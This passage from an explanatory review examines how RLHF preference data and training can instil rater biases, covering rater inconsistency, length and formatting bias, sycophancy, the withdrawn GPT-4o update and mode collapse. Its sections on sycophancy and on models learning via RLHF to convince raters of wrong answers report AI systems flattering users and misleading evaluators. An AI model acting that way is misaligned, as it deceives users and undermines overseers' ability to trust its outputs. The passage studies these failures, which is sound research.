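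The temporal test presents the same item again, preferably in another session and with at least 20 other items in between. A low score suggests non-attitudes. The framing test changes the wording but not the meaning, and a low score suggests constructed preferences. The order test reverses the positions of the two answers, which exposes raters who favour one side of the screen or do not read carefully. The cross-item test compares a rater's answers to different questions about the same value, such as privacy. If her answers are unrelated, she may have no coherent view on privacy, or a real view that has not settled.

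The temporal test is cheap, since repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job would add about $250. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, but this gives only a rough measure of each person. A rater who clicks at random has about a 6% chance of making the same choice on 14 or more of 20 repeated items, so among hundreds of raters, a few random clickers would look fairly reliable.

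All four tests can miss differences in how raters interpret the same question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently and pass every test, although they have answered different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for such differences by interviewing raters and comparing how different groups respond to the same items.

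These tests can also miss shared biases. A rater who always favours the longer answer will choose it again next week, whichever side of the screen it is on and however the question is worded. The order test can reveal a habit of choosing the left-hand answer because it changes the answers' positions, but none of the tests changes their length. A consistent rater has a stable tendency, but she may not endorse it on reflection.

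### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that in PluriHarms, the half of raters who seemed more consistent gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. According to the paper, removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

"Inconsistent" has a different meaning in this part of the paper. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A ratio of 1 means the rater's scores for that theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. Most raters had average ratios below 1, so their answers had some structure.

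This measure can make careful raters look inconsistent, because one theme can contain both mild and serious requests. Suppose one rater scores five privacy prompts between 90 and 100, while another scores them from 10 to 95 because she thinks some are harmless. The second rater will usually seem less consistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully. The 13-point difference could be partly due to raters who call almost everything in a sensitive theme harmful.

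To count reversed verdicts, the researchers simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Removing either half therefore changed some verdicts. The researchers did not report what happens when they remove a random half, so we cannot tell how many of the reversals were due to inconsistency. They also did not train a reward model on the filtered data, and they say nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve one.

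Developers would also struggle to screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because age, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who would have a high ratio.

Much of the inconsistency could be due to inattention. A person paid to score hundreds of replies may place the slider carelessly, which would explain the three scores for "Hello" without any theory of non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and who are consistent on clear-cut items, and that it varies with wording and type of content. Inattention is therefore unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency, but it remains a plausible explanation for the greetings. A rater can pass an attention check and still skim a greeting, since attention is most likely to lapse when there is almost nothing to judge. Whether raters are inattentive or have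 no opinion matters in practice, because slower work and better pay might fix inattention but would not give raters opinions they lack.

Another objection is that the Boltzmann model already allows for unstable answers. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, the model treats this as a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often right. The objection fails when a rater's choice depends on an irrelevant detail and the data contain only one version of that detail. If PluriHarms had included only the more alarming of the two reactor prompts, no statistical model could have detected from the scores that the wording added 15 points.

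### Disagreement between people

Two raters who disagree may each have a stable preference. Suppose that 60% of raters choose the shorter of two answers. Those raters might firmly prefer short answers while the other 40% firmly prefer long ones. Or everyone might be torn, with each person picking the shorter answer 60% of the time. The votes would look the same in both cases, but the developer could distinguish them by repeating the question. Raters with firm preferences would all give the same answer again, while torn raters would do so only 52% of the time.

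*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied disagreement in two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs on which every rater had at most a slight preference.

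The researchers then examined samples of the disputed pairs to find likely causes, and could assign several to one pair. Answer length was the most common, appearing in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace made a better gift, one answer discussed the considerations in 356 words and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Other common causes were formatting and ambiguous requests. Errors in the answers were a likely cause in 14% of one sample and 24% of the other.

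Earlier work found that raters favour longer answers on average, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be. A model trained to satisfy the average bias towards length will therefore write too much for a sizeable minority.

They conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste rather than mistakes. In support of this, the answers differed in ways that people could reasonably care about. But each rater judged each pair only once, so we cannot tell whether someone who chose the brief answer about necklaces would choose it again. Raters might also have agreed about the answers' qualities but disagreed about what "better" meant. The researchers who identified the causes of disagreement agreed with one another only moderately, which suggests that the causes are hard to recognise from the texts.

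A developer would need to respond differently in each case. If people have stable and conflicting tastes, the developer can fit the model to individual users. If they interpret the question differently, a clearer question would help. If they have no opinion, neither change will give them one.

Standard reward models do not distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues trained some on the majority's choice and others on every rater's choice. Both kinds predicted about as strong a preference on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. A language model trained on such rewards learns to write confidently for one side of a dispute. The researchers propose reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. A developer could use such a model to find where raters' choices are split, but not to tell whether the raters disagree with one another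 or are each undecided.

### How the question shapes the answer

Even raters who want the same thing can give different answers, because a question such as "Which do you prefer?" leaves them to decide what to compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a driving game. A vehicle moves around a grid, usually losing one point per move. It gains one point for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The researchers taught participants these values, then asked them to compare pairs of clips, most three moves long.

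A rater could judge a clip by its partial return, which is the total points the vehicle collects during the clip, or by its regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. In the researchers' example, one vehicle collects more points during its clip, but the other vehicle's driver makes better decisions.

These two rules can predict very different choices. Suppose both vehicles start six moves from the destination. Vehicle A spends three moves collecting two coins and ends up nine moves away, while vehicle B drives three moves straight towards the destination. During the clip, A scores −1 and B scores −3, so A has the higher partial return. If both then drive perfectly, A will finish with 40 points and B with 44. If 44 is the best possible result, A has a regret of 4 and B has a regret of 0. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a rater who compares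 partial returns will choose A 88% of the time, while one who compares regret will choose A only 2% of the time.

Most RLHF algorithms assume partial return. If raters choose B because it is better driving, such an algorithm may infer that they dislike coins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make raters follow whichever rule the algorithm assumed, instead of changing the algorithm. The table gives the results for the main experiments, in which the effects of each move were predictable.

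| What the researchers did | Did choices move towards partial return? | Did choices move towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | Yes | Yes |
| Taught participants to calculate it | Yes | Yes |
| Taught them in one game, then tested them in another | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | Yes, slightly | No clear effect |

Displaying the numbers worked well, but a developer could not do this in practice because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn. Teaching is practical, but learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game may have tired participants, who reported more difficulty concentrating. Participants in the second game also leaned towards regret without any teaching, so the lesson had less to change.

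In the experiment on wording, people asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made choices a little closer to partial return than people asked "Which path do you prefer?" The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved choices slightly towards regret, but chance could explain the difference. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the expected outcome, but it moved their choices significantly towards regret. So even researchers who choose a question carefully may not predict how people will interpret it.

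The changes usually helped the algorithm too. When it assumed the rule the changes had steered raters towards, it more often learned a reward function that produced near-perfect driving. The main exception was teaching people partial return and testing them in the same game, which made the learned rewards worse.

The experiments on teaching and wording were small, with nine or ten participants in each group after exclusions. The researchers removed 33 of 60 people from the first wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the first teaching experiment, for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the teaching experiment, they removed one of the 11 people taught about regret but nine of 19 in each of the other two groups, so the groups may have differed in more than what they were taught.

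Participants may still have had preferences. A sensible person could say that vehicle A has the better immediate outcome and that vehicle B reflects better decisions, because these are different questions. A developer who asks a vague question may misinterpret the answers. Partial return and regret normally make the same predictions when raters compare single replies, as in most language model training. The difference between them will matter more if developers ask raters to compare long conversations or the work of AI agents over many steps.

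### Rating as a survey

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), *Helpful, harmless, honest? RLHF as survey design and content moderation*, for the view that preference modelling is survey design. On this view, a rater's choice is an answer to a particular question on a particular form, and developers should design the form as carefully as a pollster would.

Raters adjust their answers to what they think the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow. These people may know exactly what they prefer, but a developer who treats their answers as personal taste will still misunderstand them.

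The choice of raters also matters. Xu, Santosh and Plank, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and recommend that developers decide which population to represent and recruit raters to match it. They cite an analysis which found that after 2022, the developers of major models almost stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds or training. They also want developers to publish each rater's answers instead of only the majority answer. Other researchers could then study disagreement between raters, although they would still need repeated questions to measure how much one rater's answers vary.

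Survey researchers have long known that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the responses. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving raters an "unsure" option and not penalising them for using it. This should remove some non-attitudes, as long as raters recognise when they have no opinion. They also recommend leaving greetings out of preference data and asking raters to judge accuracy, completeness and clarity separately. Separate judgments would make rating more like choosing a home from a table of listed attributes, though something unlisted, such as tone, could still affect each score.

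## How training enlarges a bias that raters do not notice

Raters with a consistent bias pass the consistency tests, and a reward model fitted to their choices learns the bias. The final step of RLHF can then enlarge it, so that the language model gives one kind of answer almost every time even though raters favoured it only slightly.

### From a slight lean to a fixed habit

In the final step, the developer trains the language model to earn a higher average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities differ from the starting model's. A weight, λ, sets the penalty's strength, so a smaller λ lets the model move further from the starting model to earn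 more reward.

Suppose the model can answer in style A or style B. It starts by using A with probability s and ends by using it with probability p. Training looks for the p that maximises

p r(A) + (1 − p) r(B) − λ [p ln(p/s) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − s))]

The first two terms are the average reward and the bracket is the divergence. At the maximum, a small change in p makes no difference to the total, which gives

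r(A) − r(B) = λ [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(s/(1 − s))]

Dividing by λ and taking exponentials gives the final odds of style A:

p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ)

The same rule holds for any number of possible answers. The trained model's probability for each one is proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/λ).

Suppose the two styles are equally good, the starting model uses each half the time, and raters choose A in 60% of comparisons without noticing that style affects their choices. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the fitted reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. At λ = 1, the final odds are 1.5 to 1, so the trained model reproduces the raters' 60:40 split. At λ = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model uses style A 98% of the time. The table shows how often it uses style A for other rater splits and values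 of λ.

| Raters' lean | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55:45 | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60:40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

A model that had learned to imitate the raters' split would reach the same percentages if its developer lowered the temperature to λ. RLHF, however, builds the bias into the model, so it appears even at a temperature of 1.

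Training enlarges the effect of good judgments in the same way. If raters prefer correct answers to incorrect ones 80:20, the odds of a correct answer at λ = 0.1 rise to about a million to one. RLHF would be much less useful without this effect. A strong preference for correctness also outweighs a weak one for style, so a wrong answer in style A still gets a lower reward than a correct one in style B. The bias does the most damage when raters cannot tell which answer is correct, because then nothing in the reward offsets it.

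### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the raters' bias exactly, but it may learn a stronger one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines four reward models trained on the same dataset. It compares how often certain features appeared in the answers people chose with how the models scored answers altered to contain those features. If a reward model responds to a feature more strongly than people do, it may have strengthened a weak pattern in the data before the final step enlarges it further.

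The calculation also assumes that training finds the best possible probabilities, but real algorithms only approximate them, and developers can stop training early. The result also depends on the starting model. If it used style A only 1% of the time, the same lean at λ = 0.1 would raise that to 37% instead of 98%.

Finally, the effect of λ depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. A λ of 0.1 may therefore have a stronger or weaker effect at one company than at another. The example shows how a small bias can grow, but it cannot be used to predict how large the bias will be in any commercial model.

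### Length and formatting

Wu trained reward models on the HH-RLHF dataset and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its reward. Optimisation can exploit even a weak correlation like this. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Singhal and colleagues with a reward model built from votes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. A language model trained to maximise this model's reward wrote longer answers of lower quality.

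The voters in that experiment may not have been biased. They may have voted for long answers because those answers explained more. A reward model can learn to reward length instead of explanation, and a language model can then earn reward by adding words that explain nothing. In that case, length would be a misleading cue, like the dashboard light in the driving example.

Some of the bias may even come from the reward model itself. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels at random, the correlation between the model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. With half of the labels reversed, they carried no information about anyone's preferences, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39, so it cannot have learned that tendency from the raters.

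Formatting and presentation raise a similar difficulty. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from two AI models. It warns that an answer's style can bias votes and is hard to separate from what users really prefer. It also suggests that an answer may seem more fluent or reliable because it appears faster. Both this paper and Lambert mention prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer has too much influence on the verdict.

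These findings do not show that raters are unaware of what influences them. Someone who likes headings and full explanations may know that they do. Speed and opening words seem more likely to go unnoticed, since few people would think of them as reasons for a preference, but this is an inference from experiments like the one with stockings. Lambert notes that developers can detect and reduce length and formatting biases more easily than sycophancy, so it matters less whether raters are aware of them.

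### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did much of the early work on whether preference data encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They fitted a statistical model to predict raters' choices from these features. It correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model did.

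No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

On its own, a lean of 56:44 would become 92:8 at λ = 0.1. But when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased while others decreased. They suggest this was because the reward also depended on other features. Still, when they used this reward model to pick the best of several answers, the chosen answers were less truthful than when they first prompted it to favour truthfulness.

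The assistants of that time were often sycophantic. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27%. But all five assistants in the study had already been trained on human feedback, so these figures do not show how much of the sycophancy that training caused.

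Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the exponential formula to predict when RLHF will make a model more sycophantic. For prompts in which the user has a false belief, they divide the model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Agreement increases if the average of exp(reward/λ) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. When λ is large, this is nearly the same as comparing the two groups' average rewards. When λ is small, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

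For example, suppose a model starts by agreeing half the time, and every correction gets a reward of 0. Nine out of ten agreeing answers get −1, but the tenth is unusually charming and gets 2. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and gentle training (λ = 2) reduces agreement from 50% to 45%. Stronger training (λ = 0.5) raises it from 50% to 85%, because the model learns to give the charming answer. A developer who tested only gentle training would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce agreement too.

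Shapira and colleagues also work out which rater biases produce such a reward. The strength of each preference matters, so raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without producing one. If raters lean 55:45 towards agreement in nine pairs but 95:5 towards correction in a tenth, the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones, and the average reward favours correction.

To measure how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, which the researchers scored with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the corrections scored higher on most prompts.

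They then tested whether these averages predicted the effect of optimisation, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Selecting from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had the higher average reward, and less sycophantic on the others. This supports the theory's account of the direction of change, although best-of-N selection is simpler than full RLHF.

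The reason raters lean towards agreement is less clear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may like an answer that feels supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. A rater who wants the model to be kind could know that she is rewarding agreement. One who shares the belief will think she is rewarding accuracy, so she cannot report the bias even if she explains her choice honestly. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is certain to share the user's beliefs.

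Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Some of those people probably failed to notice that the answer was wrong. But their choices alone cannot show whether they were also unaware of their own preference for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. This requires detecting agreement reliably during training, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only by what it leaves out. The penalty also works only for a bias that someone has already identified.

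### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

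The exponential formula shows how this could happen even if each signal kept scoring the same answer higher. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while user feedback scores the agreeable answer 0.2 higher. Their sum is then 0.1 higher for the honest answer. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, training with λ = 0.1 produces a model that gives the agreeable answer 27% of the time. If the developer halves the weight of the main signal, the sum is 0.05 higher for the agreeable answer, and its share rises to 62%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not say how much each of its changes had contributed.

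OpenAI's pre-release checks mostly looked good. Its automated evaluations did not measure sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the other results and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

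The testers' reaction is slight evidence of self-knowledge, since they noticed that something was wrong even though they had not identified it as sycophancy. The thumbs-up data are weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because a user who rewards flattery may know that he enjoys it, like the person who preferred the flattering assessment of her business plan.

### Familiar-sounding text

Models often give less varied answers after preference training than before it, which researchers call mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of this to typicality bias, a tendency for raters to favour familiar text, and report finding the bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes the bias more precisely: raters tend to choose answers to which a pretrained model assigns higher probability, even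 among equally correct answers.

Training strengthens the model's existing tendencies because this bias favours whatever the model was already most likely to write. Suppose raters' taste for familiar text adds α times the logarithm of an answer's starting probability to its reward. Among equally good answers, the exponential formula then makes the trained probability proportional to the starting probability raised to the power 1 + α/λ.

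Suppose a model produces three equally funny jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Raters slightly prefer the familiar, and with α = 0.4 they choose a joke over another that is half as probable 57% of the time. At λ = 0.1, the power is 5, and the trained model produces the first joke 92% of the time, the second 7% and the third 1%.

The trained model may still be able to produce the lost answers. Zhang and colleagues asked models to write several answers at once and give a probability for each. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for an answer directly.

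Other evidence points to preference training as a cause of mode collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety but preference training reduced it. After preference training, models' answers to a question all had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA.

Repetition can also come from sources other than raters' taste. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and someone called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Supervised fine-tuning can also increase or reduce variety, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match.

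Zhang and colleagues explain typicality bias with established findings from cognitive psychology. These findings make it plausible that the bias influences raters without their noticing, but the datasets do not record what raters believed about their choices. Although raters cannot know the probability a model assigns to a sentence, they may well know that they like plain, natural wording. They may also be right to like it, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

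### Answers that persuade raters

Raters may also lack the time or knowledge to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF then makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

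For the first task, the researchers trained models using one of two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from general preference data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI models. For programming, they used a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly relied on simple tests. The table shows how raters' judgments changed.

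| Task and reward | Change in how often raters approved answers | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct after training than before. The raters did not seem to put in less effort after RLHF, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs. When the researchers rewarded a model for correct answers instead, its wrong answers misled raters much less often.

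Raters on the question task also expressed complete confidence in more of the wrong answers after RLHF. This is better evidence that people failed to notice a problem than any of the work on length, agreement or familiarity, but it is imperfect because the payment scheme discouraged raters from saying they were unsure. Raters can also miss a model's errors without misunderstanding their own reasons. One rater said they agreed with a wrong answer because of its statistics. The model had invented those statistics, but the rater may still have correctly explained why they agreed.

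*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the code for these experiments. During training on the question task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, so the language model had little chance of learning to be correct. The reward models never received the passages, so they could not check whether an answer was correct and could reward only arguments that sounded right.

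Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The program for the coding task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the study's three settings and did not repeat the study with human raters.

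Given the critique, the original figures are a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They are still informative about what can happen when the reward depends only on how convincing an answer is, and not on whether it is true. According to the critique, the first author defended withholding the passages by saying that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Real raters are sometimes in that position, for instance when they judge a claim in an unfamiliar field, but it is an extreme case. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened with user feedback in real products.

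### Why ordinary checks may miss bad labels

Developers commonly check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it ranks a new pair of answers the same way the rater did. Wu tested how well this measure reveals bad labels. Wu reversed the labels on a random share of the roughly 160,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, then trained reward models of two sizes on the result, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion.

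Wu also measured the reward margin, the average difference in reward between the answer the rater chose and the other answer. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, and reversing about 33% halved it in the larger one. But pairwise accuracy hardly changed at first. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

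Most of the difference can be explained by arithmetic. Random errors shrink a reward gap but leave the same answer ahead, as in the earlier example of raters who sometimes click at random. Even with 30% of the labels reversed, an answer that raters chose 73% of the time still wins 59% of comparisons, although its lead in reward falls from about 1 to about 0.37. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward, so it starts to fall when the gaps are small enough for errors in fitting the model to change the order.

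Reversing labels on close pairs did more damage than reversing them on clear ones. Wu compared two sets of reward models trained with 30% of their labels reversed. The smaller model changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs when the reversed labels were on the pairs with the smallest margins, compared with 23% when they were on the pairs with the largest margins. Raters probably make mistakes most often on close pairs, so experiments that reverse labels at random may understate the harm.

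Wu then tested how well reward models trained on partly reversed labels select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from increasingly large groups of them. Wu used the reward model trained on unaltered labels to measure whether the selected answers had improved. The improvement shrank as the share of reversed labels rose, and with half of them reversed, the selected answers were no better than answers picked at random.

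Even so, the scores that each damaged reward model gave its own selections kept rising as the groups grew. They had to, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest in any smaller group drawn from those 64. A developer who saw only those scores would think that selection was working. Damaging half the labels is extreme, but a rising score is equally uninformative when the damage is smaller.

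The judge in this experiment was another reward model, trained on choices that contained mistakes and biases. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were noisy before any were reversed, and even the unaltered reward model gave somewhat higher rewards to longer answers. The experiment therefore measures how far the selections departed from the preferences recorded in the original labels, which may differ from what people would find better. Both reward models were much smaller than those that companies use, and the larger one tolerated more reversed labels.

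Random reversals are also an imperfect stand-in for a shared bias, because they weaken existing differences between answers, while a shared bias can create new ones. Wu reversed labels only in the training data, so accuracy on the test data could fall. If raters share a bias towards long answers, the test labels will contain it too, and a reward model that learns the bias will have higher pairwise accuracy because it will agree with the raters more often.

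## Methods for finding biases that raters cannot report

Raters cannot report influences they have not noticed. Researchers have therefore looked for patterns in raters' choices, edited answers to see which changes alter those choices, and asked AI judges which choices look biased.

### Recovering the rules behind choices

The simplest way to find a bias is to guess what it might be and measure it. But nobody can guess every feature that matters, so some newer methods generate the guesses automatically.

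In Constitutional AI, a language model applies written principles to produce preferences. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse, starting with preference data and looking for a short list of principles that would reproduce it.

A language model reads one pair of answers at a time, along with the rater's choice, and suggests rules that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining rule to all the pairs, marking which answer the rule favours or marking the rule as irrelevant. The researchers discard rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or do not help reproduce the choices, and they rank the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones. The best few rules form a constitution, which the researchers check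 by having an AI judge use it to predict choices on new pairs.

To test whether a constitution drawn from preference pairs could recover preferences that the AI judge did not share, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a set of human judgments. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 27% of the time without a constitution and 66% of the time with one drawn from only 65 pairs.

They then used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 rules from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand the ones that looked undesirable, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. The table shows how often raters chose the answer each rule favoured in the pairs where it applied. A rule unrelated to people's choices would score about 50%.

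| Rule: choose the answer that | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly long | 52.2% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| uses a numbered list | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.6% |
| puts neutrality before information | too few pairs | 40.8% | 58.0% |

The lean towards long answers is small, but the rule applied to about 97% of the pairs in Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In the earlier example of how training enlarges a bias, a lean of 57:43 would become about 94:6 at λ = 0.1. The preference for numbered lists is stronger but applied to fewer pairs, between 12% and 46% depending on the dataset.

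A rule such as "choose the longer answer" can predict choices even when nobody followed it, because people may choose long answers for the information in them. Findeis and colleagues also warn that different constitutions can reproduce the same data equally well. Some constitutions they extracted from AlpacaEval included a principle favouring verbose or redundant answers, which the raters probably did not follow consciously.

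Another weakness is that the rules come from a language model explaining single choices. The model is in much the same position as the observers in the job-applicant experiment, who guessed which details would plausibly matter. Testing removes wrong rules, but it cannot add a rule that the model never suggested because it was implausible.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by identifying how the answers differ before considering which ones people chose. They convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. The result represents the difference between the two answers, but a reader can't interpret any single number in it.

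To make the differences readable, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns a set of features and rebuilds each list of numbers from only a few of them. It learns 32 features for each dataset and uses about four per pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as one answer using emojis and the other not. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs where that feature is strong. Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop features whose descriptions fail. They then estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

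They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in how often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Deflects or expresses uncertainty instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
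| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |

Some of these preferences conflict. Raters in HH-RLHF marked answers down for helping with violent or illegal requests, while LMArena users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Combining the two datasets would therefore train a model on contradictory signals. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, a reward model's score on a safety test rose by 37% and its general performance did not fall.

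Raters might acknowledge and stand by the influence of a feature on such a list. LMArena users may know that they dislike refusals, and may like headings because they make an answer easier to read. To find hidden biases, a developer would have to compare the list with the raters' instructions. If headings still added 19 points when raters had been told to ignore layout, the raters would be disobeying the instructions, perhaps without realising it.

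The features accounted for about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. The rest could reflect anything from good judgment to biases the method missed. The method can detect a preference only if the answers differ in the relevant way, and the embeddings probably contain little information about whether an answer is correct. Like the extracted rules, the features show correlations, not causes. But a reward model also learns from correlations, so the features are a useful guide to what training will reward even when they misrepresent why people made their choices.

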